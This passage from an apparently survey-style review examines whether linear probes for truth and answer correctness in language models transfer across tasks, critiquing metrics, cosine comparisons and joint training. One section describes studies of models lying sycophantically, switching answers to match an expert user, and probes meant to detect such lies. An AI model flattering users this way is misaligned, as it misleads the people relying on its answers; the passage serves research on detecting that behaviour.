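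The choice of layer may also have affected an earlier result on model size. Bao, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Probing the Geometry of Truth*, trained probes on plain statements about six topics and tested them on the negations. Transfer failed on all six topics for Llama-2-7B, succeeded on four for Llama-2-13B and Llama-3.1-8B, and succeeded on all six for Llama-3.1-70B-Instruct. Bao and colleagues infer that more capable models represent truth more consistently, and that the failures Levinstein and Herrmann found came from the model, not the probe. But they counted any AUROC above 0.5 as a success, and they probed each model at only one layer. For Llama-3.1-8B this was layer 12 or 13, close to where t_G and t_P are equally long, so transfer might have succeeded on more topics a few layers later.

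As a control, Bao and colleagues also tested Llama-3.1-8B with random weights. Probes trained on statements about animals scored between 0.50 and 0.58, compared with 1.0 for the trained model. The direction therefore comes from what the model learned in training, not from the probe.

### Counting and arithmetic

Cities and translations require a model to recall facts. Poulis and colleagues also used statements that require it to keep track of intermediate results:

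| Task | Example | Probes trained on the same task |
|---|---|---|
| One fact | The city of Paris is in France. | Almost perfect from early layers |
| One negated fact | The city of Paris is not in Australia. | Almost perfect from early or middle layers |
| Two facts | Two statements about cities joined by "and" | Almost perfect from early or middle layers |
| Counting, two cities | Exactly 2 of the following cities are in France: Paris, Marseille. | Almost perfect from early or middle layers |
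| Counting, five cities | The same with a list of five | About 0.82, in later layers |
| Counting, six cities | The same for two countries at once | Imperfect, in later layers |
| One operation | 37 + 15 = 52 | Good, in later layers |
| Two or three operations | (37 + 15) − 4 = 48 | Weak, in later layers |

With two cities, the model can check each one separately and doesn't have to count. The score dropped as soon as the list had three cities, and longer lists lowered it only a little more. Poulis and colleagues therefore think the difficulty is counting.

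At layer 25, a probe trained on sums with one operation reached an average AUROC of 0.96 on the three tasks that involve only recall. This is some of the best evidence for a shared direction, because the probe's training data included no statements about cities. But probes trained on easier tasks did badly on harder ones. A probe trained on counting with lists of two cities scored 0.57 on lists of five, while a probe trained on lists of five scored 0.82. A probe trained on sums with two operations scored below 0.65 on sums with three.

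These failures have at least two possible causes. In the five-city task, the hidden states evidently contain some information about truth that the two-city probe misses. The better probe may have found another truth direction, or it may rely on a peculiarity of the task. With three operations, even a probe trained on that task does poorly, and the model may not have worked out the answer. The false sums were wrong by at most 10, so a rough estimate would often not be enough to identify them. A truth direction can't separate statements whose truth the model has not determined, and Poulis and colleagues did not check whether the models could judge these statements when asked. The arithmetic probes also had only 700 training examples for 4,096 weights, which may have lowered their scores.

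### The effect of an instruction

In most of this research, the model reads a bare statement. Poulis and colleagues compared this with a prompt that first asks "Is the following correct?" and ends with "Answer:". To compare the resulting directions w and v, they used cosine similarity:

cos(w, v) = w·v / (|w| |v|)

Cosine similarity is 1 when two directions are the same, 0 when they are at right angles and −1 when they are opposite. For the recall tasks, the directions with and without the instruction were almost at right angles. Directions from differently worded instructions were very similar.

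The instruction also improved transfer to the recall tasks. The probe trained on sums with one operation improved from 0.96 to 1.0, and the one trained on sums with two operations went from weak transfer to 0.96. Transfer to the harder counting tasks stayed poor. In the Gemma models, the benefit appeared mainly when probes trained on counting were tested on recall, so the effect varies by model family.

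Poulis and colleagues tested whether any extra text would have the same effect. A meaningless opening, "Green table running bright", also shifted the direction, but by less, and did not improve transfer. Surprisingly, the question "Is the following correct?" had little effect on the direction without the word "Answer" at the end.

This suggests that researchers measure different things with the two prompts. After "Answer", the model is about to give a verdict, and the hidden state probably encodes the coming "yes" or "no". Marks and Tegmark found such states at the end of their prompts, separate from those at the end of the statement. A verdict has the same form whether the statement is about a sum or a city, which would explain the better transfer. If so, the direction found after an instruction may represent the model's answer, and its broad transfer is weaker evidence that the model represents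 truth in a single way as it reads.

### Statements and answers

All the main evidence for and against a single truth direction comes from models reading statements that researchers wrote. Marks and Tegmark explicitly exclude question answering because, in their terms, "What country is Paris in? France" has no truth value.

The distinction matters because the false statements paired each city with a country drawn more or less at random, so a probe for association could classify almost every affirmative statement correctly. When a model answers a question itself, its wrong answer is often one that it associates with the subject, such as Chicago for Barack Obama's birthplace. The model then associates both the right and the wrong answer with the subject, so a direction that depends on association becomes much less useful, even in sentences without negation. A general truth direction might still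 separate such answers, but its success on statements about cities is little evidence that it would.

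## How probes fare when moved to another task

When a probe for answer correctness is applied to another task, both the form of the answers and the kinds of mistakes change. Orgad and colleagues tested how well probes transfer by training one on each of their ten datasets and applying it to all ten.

### Ten datasets in every combination

For each target dataset, Orgad and colleagues first found the layer and token where a probe trained on that dataset did best. They then trained probes on the other nine datasets at the same layer and token, and applied them to the target. For Mistral-7b-instruct, most of these transferred probes scored above 0.5, but few scored higher than output confidence alone did on the target, so the scores above 0.5 are weak evidence of a shared signal.

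Most of the exceptions fell into two groups. Probes transferred among TriviaQA, HotpotQA and Movies, which all require recalling facts, and among Winobias, Winogrande and NLI, which the researchers class as common-sense reasoning. A probe trained on TriviaQA also worked on Math, but not the other way round, and the researchers could not explain why. They conclude that models have many "skill-specific" truthfulness mechanisms and no universal one. The other three models showed the same broad pattern but differed enough that the researchers suspect each may encode truthfulness in its own way.

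The asymmetry between TriviaQA and Math may come from their training data. Math had only about 2,000 training examples, compared with 10,000 for TriviaQA, and its answers are all numbers, so a probe trained on it learns from a narrower range of mistakes. Difficulty could matter too. In *Introspective Uncertainty Estimation for LLM-Based Code Generation* (2026), probes trained on the harder of two coding benchmarks worked well on the easier one.

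Choosing the layer and token to suit the target dataset helps the transferred probe, because the choice relies on labelled answers that someone with a new task might not have. It can also hurt, because the source dataset's clearest signal may be at another layer. If a TriviaQA probe works best at layer 15 but layer 25 is best for the target, the test uses the TriviaQA probe from layer 25, however weak it is. A low score might therefore mean that the two signals differ, or only that they are strongest at different layers.

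### Counting a reversed signal as success

Orgad and colleagues did not report the ordinary AUROC for transfer. They used

score = max(AUC, 1 − AUC)

so a probe with an AUC of 0.2 on the new task gets 0.8. This makes sense if the question is whether a direction learned on one task carries any information on another. A probe that reliably ranks wrong answers above right ones does carry information, and a few labelled answers are enough to discover that it needs reversing. Without those labels, though, a user would accept the wrong answers and reject the right ones.

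The formula also makes 0.5 the lowest possible score. Suppose a probe has learned only to score longer answers higher. Its AUC might be 0.6 on a task where longer answers are somewhat more often right, and 0.4 on one where they are more often wrong. Both count as 0.6. Almost any direction will be slightly related to correctness on a given task, positively or negatively, so it is unsurprising that most of the scores exceeded 0.5.

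This score can count a reversed ranking as perfect transfer. For example, a probe that tracks only whether a city and a country are associated would rank true plain statements above false ones. On negated statements its ranking would reverse, but it would still get a perfect score.

### Subtracting output confidence

The claim that most of the apparent transfer is not real rests mainly on subtracting a baseline's score from the transferred probe's. The baseline is the minimum logit over the exact answer tokens, which requires no training and so doesn't depend on transfer between tasks. The table gives the AUROC of this baseline and of a probe trained on the target task, both for Mistral-7b-instruct. The last column shows the lead a transferred probe would have over the baseline if it did as well as the target's own probe.

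| Target | Minimum logit, exact answer | Probe trained on the target | Largest likely lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.75 | 0.85 | 0.10 |
| HotpotQA | 0.77 | 0.85 | 0.08 |
| Movies | 0.74 | 0.81 | 0.07 |
| HotpotQA with context | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.08 |
| Natural Questions with context | 0.69 | 0.86 | 0.17 |
| Winobias | 0.53 | 0.92 | 0.39 |
| Winogrande | 0.48 | 0.84 | 0.36 |
| NLI | 0.54 | 0.93 | 0.39 |
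| Math | 0.71 | 0.92 | 0.21 |
| IMDB | 0.87 | 0.97 | 0.10 |

A transferred probe that scored 0.65 would beat the output-confidence baseline by 0.17 on Winogrande but trail it by 0.22 on IMDB. Even a useless probe comes out ahead on Winogrande, since the transfer score cannot fall below 0.5 and the baseline is 0.48. The common-sense tasks therefore stand out partly because output confidence barely predicts correctness on them. On the recall tasks, a probe could transfer nearly perfectly and still beat the baseline by less than 0.1.

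There is also a problem of logic. Orgad and colleagues infer from the small differences that the transferred probes probably rely on information already available in the logits. But two predictors can have equal scores and make different mistakes. Suppose the probe and the confidence score each have an AUROC of 0.75, and that each follows a bell curve with the same spread for right and wrong answers. How well they do together depends on the correlation ρ between them among answers of the same kind. If d is the distance between the two bell curves in standard deviations, the best combination has

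d(combined) = d · √(2 / (1 + ρ))

| Correlation ρ | Probe minus confidence | AUROC of the two combined |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.75 |
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.78 |
| 0 | 0 | 0.83 |

The subtraction gives zero in all three cases, although the probe adds nothing in the first and a good deal in the last. A probe that does worse than confidence can still be useful. If a probe had an AUROC of 0.65 and was uncorrelated with the confidence score, combining the two would raise the AUROC from 0.75 to about 0.78, while the subtraction would give −0.10.

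The same inference appears in *A Heckler in the Hidden State* (2026), which studies models that write code by filling in masked text rather than strictly from left to right. On one such model, DiffuCoder-7B, a correctness probe scored 0.842 and output entropy scored 0.838. The paper concludes that hidden states appear to offer little gain over entropy, but it did not combine the two scores.

Judging by the subtraction, a simple confidence score is usually a better choice than a probe trained on another task.

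### Testing for added value

Li and colleagues' method of adding hidden states to a detector that already uses confidence can be adapted to transferred probes. Researchers would combine the probe and the confidence score on the target task:

p = sigmoid(α·c + β·s + γ)

Here c is the confidence score and s is the score from the probe trained on another task. Only α, β and γ are fitted to the target task, so a modest number of labelled answers is enough. If p ranks new answers better than c does, the probe's score adds information about correctness that c lacks. Orgad and colleagues did not run this test.

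*Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* reports a similar comparison within a single task and shows how much the method of comparison matters. On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, length and token confidence together had an AUROC of 0.731, and hidden states alone had 0.745. Subtracting the first score from the second would give a gain of 0.014. But adding the hidden states to the other features raised the AUROC from 0.731 to 0.797, a gain of 0.066 with a margin of error that excluded zero.

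Those labels were poor, since many answers counted as wrong only because the model ran out of tokens, so the figures are weak evidence about mathematics. The result also depends on what the baseline includes, as the paper's logic puzzles show. On 599 new puzzles, hidden states added 0.095 to a baseline of length and confidence. Once the baseline also included the number of steps in the proof and the length of the prompt, they added only 0.032, which was within the margin of error. The baseline in a test of transfer should therefore include the difficulty of the question as well as confidence.

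In *Toward Better Generalisation in Uncertainty Estimators*, Ha and Vo (2025) trained a classifier on hidden states and a few measures of output probability from one dataset, then tested it on another. Adding the probability measures improved results in most cases but worsened them in some. The classifier had learned its feature weights on the original task, and it sometimes gave most weight to hidden-state features that did not carry over. These results show how adding confidence measures affects a transferred probe, but showing whether the probe adds anything to those measures would require comparing the combination with the measures alone.

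### Which tasks go together

Ha and Vo also tested hidden states alone, taken from layer 15 at the answer's last token. The table gives the AUROC for Llama-2-7B on three sets of short-answer questions, and scores below 0.5 are not reversed. TriviaQA tests recall, SQuAD tests reading a passage, and Winogrande tests common sense.

| Trained on | Tested on TriviaQA | Tested on SQuAD | Tested on Winogrande |
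|---|---|---|---|
| TriviaQA | 0.80 | 0.73 | 0.55 |
| SQuAD | 0.67 | 0.80 | 0.55 |
| Winogrande | 0.56 | 0.57 | 0.78 |
| The two other datasets | 0.66 | 0.74 | 0.57 |

Probes transfer poorly between Winogrande and the other tasks, as expected if the signals are skill-specific. But they transfer fairly well between recall and reading tasks, even though the model answers one from memory and the other from a text in the prompt. The same pattern held for multiple-choice questions. A probe trained on RACE, a reading test, scored 0.66 on MMLU, a test of academic knowledge, compared with 0.72 for a probe trained on MMLU itself. Probes trained on SWAG, a test of common sense, scored no more than 0.55 on either RACE or MMLU. Whether the model has to remember the answer therefore doesn't by itself explain which tasks transfer to each other.

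Probes don't always transfer between similar-looking tasks either. *Representation-based Broad Hallucination Detectors Fail to Generalize Out of Distribution* (2025) compared linear probes with more elaborate detectors on RAGTruth, where annotators marked unsupported text, and on SQuAD. Both kinds of detector performed close to chance on the dataset they were not trained on. The more elaborate detectors had no clear advantage even on data from the dataset they were trained on.

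### The angles between probes

Azizian, Kirchhof and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometries of Truth Are Orthogonal Across Tasks*, asked why transfer fails, and looked for the answer in the probes' weights. They used seven datasets:

- TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, which ask general factual questions
- SQuAD, which asks about a passage
- BioASQ, which asks about biology
- SVAMP and GSM8K, which set simple and harder arithmetic problems

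The researchers trained linear probes on the instruct versions of Qwen 2.5 7B, Llama 3.1 8B and Phi 4 Mini, using the last layer and a layer about three quarters of the way up. They probed the token that ends the response and the one before it, but did not locate the exact answer within the response. A language model judged whether each answer was correct.

Probes transferred among TriviaQA, Natural Questions and SimpleQA, but not between these datasets and biology or mathematics. The recall results agree with those of Orgad and colleagues, although the two studies used different models, labels and tokens.

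Azizian and colleagues then calculated the cosine similarity between the probes. Most pairs were below 0.5, which they describe as nearly orthogonal, but the probes for TriviaQA and Natural Questions had a similarity above 0.7. Pairs with higher similarity tended to transfer better, with a correlation of 0.59.

"Nearly orthogonal" overstates how different the probes' directions are. A cosine of 0.5 is an angle of 60 degrees. Qwen's hidden states have 3,584 dimensions, and two random directions in that space would usually have a cosine within about 0.03 of zero. Two probes with a cosine of 0.3 are therefore far more similar than chance would explain, although part of the similarity could come from features unrelated to correctness.

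The correlation of 0.59 means that the angle accounts for about 35 per cent of the variation in transfer. The correlation is also less certain than its very small p-value suggests, because the 42 comparisons involve only seven probes. The angle between two probes is the same in both directions, so it cannot explain why the TriviaQA probe transfers to Math but not the reverse.

A low cosine doesn't guarantee that two probes behave differently. Suppose two numbers in the hidden state always rise and fall together, and one probe uses only the first while the other uses only the second. The cosine between their weights is zero, but they give every answer the same score. Transfer depends on how the probes' scores correlate on actual hidden states, which Azizian and colleagues did not report.

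The same example bears on their next experiment. They trained sparse probes, replacing the usual penalty on large weights with

λ · Σ |w(i)|

which pushes most of the weights to exactly zero. These probes worked as well as the ordinary ones. The dimensions they used overlapped by more than 30 per cent for TriviaQA and Natural Questions, but by less than 15 per cent for most pairs. Azizian and colleagues take this as evidence that different tasks rely on different features. But when two dimensions carry the same information, this penalty tends to keep one and drop the other, and a small difference in the data can decide which. Two sparse probes can then share few dimensions and still detect the same thing.

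Knowing how much overlap to expect by chance would also help. If overlap is the number of dimensions both probes use divided by the number either uses, two probes that each picked a quarter of the dimensions at random would overlap by 14 per cent. *Sparse Reward Subsystem in Large Language Models* (2026) found that the individual neurons that predict whether a model will succeed overlapped across datasets more than random selection would explain. A related probe trained on one set of mathematics problems also helped to choose reasoning steps on GSM8K, where accuracy rose from 90.7 to 94.4 per cent, though this transfer was within mathematics.

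### Why separate clusters matter less than they seem

When Azizian and colleagues plotted the hidden states in two dimensions, most tasks formed their own clusters, and the difference between right and wrong answers was small compared with the distance between tasks. They suggest this separation is probably why probes fail to transfer.

Distance alone can't have that effect on the AUROC. If every hidden state in a new task is shifted by the same vector c, a probe's total becomes

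w·(h + c) + b = (w·h + b) + w·c

If moving to another task shifts every activation by the same vector c, every answer's score on a probe with weights w changes by w·c, and the ranking of the answers stays the same. The AUROC can fall only if the difference between right and wrong answers points in a different direction or is harder to detect along w.

The threshold for accepting answers fails when the task changes. Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six tasks and used them to accept or reject answers on a seventh, aiming to accept at most 30 per cent of the wrong ones. They compared the usual threshold with two set by conformal prediction, which chooses a threshold from the scores of labelled examples.

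| Threshold | Wrong answers accepted, mean | Wrong answers accepted, 80th percentile | Right answers accepted, mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usual | 34% | 69% | 52% |
| Conformal | 25% | 47% | 56% |
| Conformal, adapted to several tasks | 9% | 23% | 24% |

The average of 34 per cent is close to the goal, but on some tasks the probe accepted more than two thirds of the wrong answers. The most cautious method met the goal but rejected three quarters of the right answers.

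### Training on many tasks at once

Azizian and colleagues trained probes on six of their datasets and tested them on the seventh. These probes did substantially worse than probes trained on the seventh, even though training on several tasks should help to cancel any peculiarities a probe picks up from one. A more flexible system, with 16 small neural networks and a component that decides which to use for each answer, also did substantially worse.

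The researchers also asked whether the target's direction could be built from the other six. They restricted the new probe to

w = α₁w₁ + α₂w₂ + … + α₆w₆

where w₁ to w₆ are the weights of the other tasks' probes, and they fitted the six coefficients to labelled answers from the target. This still fell short of a probe trained freely on the target. It is better evidence than the cosines that something about the target is missing from the other probes, because the fitting could reverse or reweight them as needed.

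The gap nearly closed when the training data included the target task. One linear probe trained on all seven tasks performed almost as well as the seven separate probes, and so did the plain sum of their weights. Azizian and colleagues take the sum's success as confirmation that the directions are orthogonal, since overlapping directions would interfere. But directions interfere only if they oppose each other. Seven identical probes would add up to the same probe with its weights multiplied by seven, which would rank answers exactly as before. The sum would therefore work whether the tasks had separate signals or a common one.

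Liu, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *On the Universal Truthfulness Hyperplane Inside LLMs*, had found better transfer after training on much more varied data. They first trained a probe for Llama-2-7b-chat on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions. It was 82 per cent accurate there and 54 per cent accurate on eight other datasets, where guessing would score 50. They then trained on 41 datasets and tested on the same eight, which covered three kinds of task absent from the training data. Accuracy rose by about 14 points, to nearly 70 per cent. Asking the model to judge the answers gave about 63 per cent.

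The variety of datasets mattered more than the number of examples. About ten examples from each dataset, or some 400 in all, were enough for good results. The importance of variety may explain why Azizian and colleagues saw so little benefit from six datasets, and why Ha and Vo gained almost nothing by adding a second.

However, the two studies are not directly comparable. Liu and colleagues supplied answers to the model instead of using ones it had written. For many datasets, they paired the reference answer with a false one written by GPT-4, in both the training and the test data. A probe could therefore improve by learning to recognize GPT-4's false answers, and this ability would transfer very well. Obeso and colleagues' entity probe, which also worked on mathematics problems, avoids this flaw because models wrote all the answers.

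If a model does much better on one task than on another, a probe trained on both can predict correctness fairly well just by recognising the task. The separate clusters make the tasks easy to tell apart, but this doesn't help the probe on a third task. Subtracting each task's average hidden state before training would remove most of this shortcut.

### Directions from fifty examples

Armstrong, Ayoobi and colleagues (2026), in *Correctness Is a Direction*, measured the angles with a simpler method that involves no fitting. For each question, they took the hidden state at the end of the right answer and subtracted the average for the wrong answers. They then averaged these differences over 50 questions to get the direction. Subtracting within each question cancels out the question's difficulty. Like Liu and colleagues, they supplied the answers, which came from multiple-choice tests.

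In five models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, most of the cosine similarities between directions from ARC-Challenge (school science), MMLU biology and TruthfulQA were below 0.17, and none exceeded 0.31. Gemma-2-2B and Qwen-2.5-7B had the highest values, while no pair in Llama-3.1-8B was above 0.10.

A direction estimated from only 50 examples is very noisy, which lowers its cosine with other directions. For Llama-3.1-8B, the average difference had a length of 11.2, in units of the typical standard deviation of one dimension. With 4,096 dimensions and 50 examples, noise alone would produce a length of about √(4,096/50), or 9. Squared lengths add, so noise accounts for roughly 82 of the squared length of 125, and the true direction for the other 43. Two estimates of the same direction from separate sets of 50 examples would then have a cosine of about 43/125, or 0.35. If the other tasks are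 equally noisy, a measured cosine of 0.10 corresponds to a true one of about 0.3. The directions seem to differ between tasks, but by less than they appear to before correcting for noise.

The researchers also used the ARC direction to choose answers on other tests. The table shows the change in accuracy, in percentage points, compared with choosing the model's most probable answer.

| Test | Qwen-2.5-1.5B | Gemma-2-2B | Llama-3.2-1B |
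|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU biology | +20.4 | +19.7 | +5.0 |
| MMLU chemistry | +4.9 | +8.4 | −4.4 |
| MMLU world history | +13.5 | +22.4 | +6.8 |
| HellaSwag (finishing a passage sensibly) | −11.0 | −16.7 | −26.7 |
| TruthfulQA | +4.8 | +12.9 | +8.6 |
| TruthfulQA, using its own direction | +41.5 | +38.1 | +44.9 |

The biology results contradict Armstrong and colleagues' explanation that this pattern comes from the angles between directions. In Qwen-2.5-1.5B, the ARC and biology directions had a cosine below 0.16, yet the ARC direction raised accuracy on biology by 20 points, while biology's own direction gave no improvement. Biology's own direction probably failed because it was poorly estimated, since MMLU provides only 10 to 30 suitable examples per subject. The HellaSwag results are weak evidence of failed transfer, because HellaSwag's own direction also lowered accuracy in Gemma and Llama.

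TruthfulQA is the clearest example of a task that needs its own probe direction. Its correct answers are often cautious and its incorrect ones confident, so that direction may depend partly on tone.

None of this carried over to text that the models wrote freely. When the researchers sampled five answers to each TriviaQA question and used the ARC direction to pick one, accuracy was 35.3 per cent, compared with 36.0 per cent for greedy decoding. Picking a correct answer whenever the sample contained one would have given 46.7 per cent. The researchers attribute the failure to the change of format, because they read the last token of each response, which might come well after the answer. They did not try the exact answer token, and the task had changed along with the format, so it is unclear whether the new task or the new format caused the failure.

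### The same place, different directions

Across these studies, the position of the signal varies much less than its direction. For Mistral-7b-instruct, the best position was either the last token of the exact answer or the token after it on all ten of Orgad and colleagues' datasets, which include film reviews, arithmetic and trivia. A researcher with a new task of this kind can therefore choose which token to probe without any labels, but a probe trained on another task will often be of little use there.

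The best layer to probe is harder to predict than the best token. Armstrong and colleagues got their best results between 56 and 70 per cent of the way through all five models, but they chose those layers using ARC alone. Probes in *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* could recognise true statements of fact in earlier layers than they could recognise correct sums.

Probes for different tasks can all find a signal at the end of the answer, but it need not be the same signal. The end is the first point where the hidden state can depend on the whole answer, so anything the model computes about the whole answer can appear there but no earlier. This could be a general judgement of truth, a separate check for each skill, or just how familiar the answer is.

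The direction can also be relearned from little data. *Training-free Truthfulness Detection via Sparse MLP Value Vectors* (2025) describes a method that selects individual components of a model whose activity correlates with true answers. Components selected on one dataset did better than chance on every other dataset, but selecting new ones using only 30 labelled examples from the target dataset usually worked better.

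## Whether failed transfer means several truth signals

Orgad and colleagues inferred from failed transfer that models have no universal truth signal, and Azizian and colleagues concluded that a model has several "geometries of truth" that cannot be reconciled. Their reasoning has this form:

1. If a model had one truth signal for every task, a probe trained on any task would find it and would work on the others.
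2. Probes trained on one task often fail on others.
3. The model therefore has no such signal.

The conclusion follows from the premises, and the evidence for failed transfer is fairly strong. The weak premise is that any probe would find a shared signal if one existed. Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) call the inference flawed for this reason in *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*. They propose that hidden states contain truth directions that range from those that work for every kind of truth to those that work for only one. A probe trained on one task may learn a mixture of these directions and mostly miss the general one.

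### How a probe can miss a shared signal

Training a probe favours whatever best separates right from wrong in the training data, whether or not it would help elsewhere. Suppose that three numbers in the hidden state matter. The first averages 1 for right answers and −1 for wrong ones on both task A and task B. The second averages 3 and −3 on task A but carries no information on task B, and the third does the reverse. All three have random noise with a standard deviation of 1. If m is the average hidden state of right answers and −m that of wrong ones, a probe with weights w has

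AUROC = Φ(√2 · (w·m) / |w|)

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution.

| Weights | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Best probe for task A: (1, 3, 0) | 1.00 | 0.67 |
| Shared number only: (1, 0, 0) | 0.92 | 0.92 |

The best probe for task A scores 0.67 on task B because it puts most of its weight on a number that is pure noise there. Another direction scores 0.92 on both tasks, but a researcher who saw only the 0.67 might conclude that the tasks have little in common.

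In *The Confidence Manifold*, Cho, Wu and colleagues (2026) found signs that transfer can fail partly because of how a probe is fitted. They trained a probe on Qwen2-7B's hidden states using TruthfulQA, then tested it on science questions (SciQ), common-sense questions (CommonsenseQA) and factual claims (FEVER). Using all 3,584 numbers in the hidden state, it scored 0.50, 0.47 and 0.69. When they first reduced the hidden states to the five dimensions most closely related to the TruthfulQA labels, the scores rose to 0.64, 0.61 and 0.79. The model and training questions were the same, so the improvement came from how they fitted the probe. Fitting explains only part of the failure, though, because probes trained on the three target datasets scored between 0.89 and 0.96.

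### Five kinds of truth

Ying and colleagues built a dataset covering five kinds of truth. Gemini 3 Pro wrote about 1,200 statements for each of four kinds, and the examples for the fifth, ethical truth, came from an existing dataset.

| Kind | True | False |
|---|---|---|
| Definitional | A triangle has three sides. | A triangle has four sides. |
| Empirical | Humans have 23 pairs of chromosomes. | Humans have 24 pairs of chromosomes. |
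| Logical | If a = b and b = c, then a equals c. | If a = b and b = c, then a never equals c. |
| Fictional | Peter Pan can fly. | Peter Pan cannot fly. |
| Ethical | The right verdict on a described action | The wrong verdict on it |

They presented each statement to Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct as if the model had written it, and trained linear probes on the hidden states at one layer, averaged over the statement's tokens. Every probe scored above 0.95 on the kind of statement it was trained on, and probes for all five kinds transferred well to the others. For example, a probe trained on definitions scored 0.99 on empirical facts.

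Gemini made some of the false statements by inserting "not" or "no" into true ones, so these words were probably more common in false statements, which could have raised the probe's scores. If a quarter of the false statements contained "not" and none of the true ones did, a probe that detected only that word would score 0.625 on every such set. That is far below 0.99, so this cannot be the main explanation. The statements of all five kinds are also easy for a large model. As *Testing the Limits of Truth Directions in LLMs* points out, Ying and colleagues varied the kind of truth but kept the difficulty similar, so their results do not show whether a direction learned from simple facts would work on long calculations.

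### Two kinds of lying

The same probes scored only about 0.55 on two further datasets.

To get examples of sycophantic lying, Ying and colleagues asked the model multiple-choice questions in science and mathematics, then asked again, adding a biography of an expert user who named a different answer. If the model switched to the user's answer, which it did in 8.5 per cent of cases, they labelled the new answer a lie. In the matching honest example, the same expert named the model's original answer and the model kept it.

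These labels assume that the model's first answer remained its real view. But the model switched more often when it had been less confident, and an expert's opinion can be a good reason to change an answer. If the new information had persuaded the model, a truth probe should not flag the answer as a lie. Keeping only questions where the first answer was correct gave similar results, but this doesn't rule out persuasion, because a model can also be persuaded to abandon a correct answer.

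To test what they call expectation-inverted lying, the researchers used Azaria and Mitchell's statements and told the model to pretend to be a dishonest person. Because the user now expected false statements, the researchers labelled the true ones as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth would therefore score near 0, not near 0.5. The instruction must have changed the hidden states enough that the probes could no longer detect literal truth well either.

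In the opposite test, a probe trained on the inverted labels scored about 0.28 on the five kinds of truth, so it ranked false statements above true ones about 72 per cent of the time. This counts as a failure under the study's labels, but the probe had clearly learned something about literal truth that carried over.

*LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (Pandey, 2026) disputes the result on sycophancy. Probes trained on sycophancy prompts distinguished true from false statements with an AUROC of 0.83 to 0.85 in three models, but only 0.61 in a fourth. Pandey suggests that ordinary probes fit features specific to each task, while the difference between two average hidden states keeps only what the tasks share. But these scores came from ordinary logistic regression probes.

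The difference in labels is a more likely explanation. Pandey labels whether the user's stated belief is wrong and probes the hidden state before the model replies. Detecting a user's false belief is very close to detecting a false statement. Ying and colleagues instead label whether the model changed its answer, so the two studies measure different properties and do not contradict each other.

The model's training also affects transfer to sycophancy. In the 70-billion-parameter Llama, probes for four of the five kinds of truth scored 0.74 on sycophancy in the base version and 0.62 in the assistant version. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, the scores were 0.74 and 0.59. Two Qwen models showed a similar change in the angles between probes, but only when the researchers penalised large weights more heavily. Poor transfer in an assistant model may therefore reflect its later training, and a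 base model from the same family may have a more widely shared signal.

### A better measure of similarity

Azizian and colleagues supported their case with the cosines between probes, most of which were below 0.5, although even a cosine of 0.3 would be far above chance. Ying and colleagues object that the ordinary cosine gives equal weight to dimensions in which the hidden states hardly vary. They use a version weighted by covariance:

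cos_Σ(w, v) = wᵀΣv / (√(wᵀΣw) · √(vᵀΣv))

Here w and v are the weights of two probes, and Σ is the covariance matrix of the hidden states in the test data. Since wᵀΣv is the covariance between the two probes' scores, the weighted cosine is the correlation between those scores on the test data. If the probes use different entries of the hidden state that always rise and fall together, their ordinary cosine is 0 but their weighted cosine is 1.

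Across pairs of datasets, the weighted cosine predicted transfer with an R² of 0.98, compared with 0.56 for the ordinary cosine. The ordinary cosine was near zero for most pairs, including some that transferred almost perfectly. In simulations with five kinds of artificial data, the weighted cosine's R² was always above 0.95, while the ordinary cosine's fell as low as 0.01.

The close fit is not very surprising. When the target's own probe separates true from false almost perfectly, its scores are nearly a substitute for the labels. Another probe's correlation with those scores is then close to its correlation with the labels, and that correlation largely determines its AUROC. If true and false examples are equally common and the second probe's scores for each follow a bell curve of the same width, correlations of 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 with the labels give AUROCs of 0.61, 0.79 and 0.97. These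 points lie almost on a straight line, as Ying and colleagues' results do.

The measure therefore doesn't show what two tasks have in common, and calculating it requires a probe already trained on the target. It is mainly useful here for showing that a low ordinary cosine is poor evidence for separate signals. The same caution applies to the "near-orthogonal subspaces" that Armstrong and colleagues describe.

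### Why joint training does not prove unity

When Ying and colleagues trained one probe on all their datasets, including both kinds of lying, it did about as well on each dataset as the best individual probe. They take this to confirm that general truth directions exist and that the single-task probes had failed to find them.

But a direction can work on every task without representing anything the tasks share. Suppose right answers average 1 and wrong answers average −1 along one axis on task A and along a perpendicular axis on task B, with noise of standard deviation 1 in every direction. Neither task's signal is then any use on the other.

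| Weights | Task A | Task B |
|---|---|---|
| Probe for task A: (1, 0) | 0.92 | 0.50 |
| Probe for task B: (0, 1) | 0.50 | 0.92 |
| Sum of the two: (1, 1) | 0.84 | 0.84 |

A probe trained on both tasks would learn the sum of the two task-specific signals and would look like a general truth detector. But it would score 0.50 on a third task whose signal lies on an axis perpendicular to both.

Ying and colleagues tested their joint probe on new statements of the same kinds it was trained on, so their result fits either interpretation. They themselves suggest that general directions may be "superpositions of domain-specific ones".

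The inverted labels are also a problem because a true statement counts as honest in the ordinary datasets and as a lie in the inverted one. A probe that scores well on both therefore cannot be tracking literal truth. It might track whether the statement is what the user asked for, or it might combine one cue that works under the ordinary prompt with another that works under the dishonest prompt.

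The amount of accuracy a joint probe loses is only weak evidence of whether tasks share a truth signal. With seven perpendicular tasks instead of two, the sum in the example would score only 0.70 on each, because six of the seven components would add only noise. Azizian and colleagues' joint probe, and the plain sum of their seven probes, lost little accuracy, which might suggest some overlap. But the loss would also be small if the hidden states for each task hardly varied along the other tasks' directions, or if right and wrong answers were easier to separate. If they averaged 3 and −3 instead of 1 and −1, the sum of seven perpendicular probes would still score 0.95. Ying and colleagues' datasets were nearly that easy to separate, so their joint probe's high scores are weak evidence either way.

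### Leaving the target out of training

Testing a probe on a task absent from its training data is a better way to tell a shared direction from a sum of local ones. Liu and colleagues did this with probes trained on 41 datasets, and also measured how much it helped to include the target in training. The table gives the average accuracy on their eight test datasets. The probe in the last column uses the difference between the average hidden states of right and wrong examples.

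| Training data | Logistic regression | Difference of averages |
|---|---|---|
| 41 datasets for other tasks | 69.2% | 70.5% |
| Also other datasets for the same task | 71.4% | 69.5% |
| Also the target dataset | 79.1% | 71.6% |

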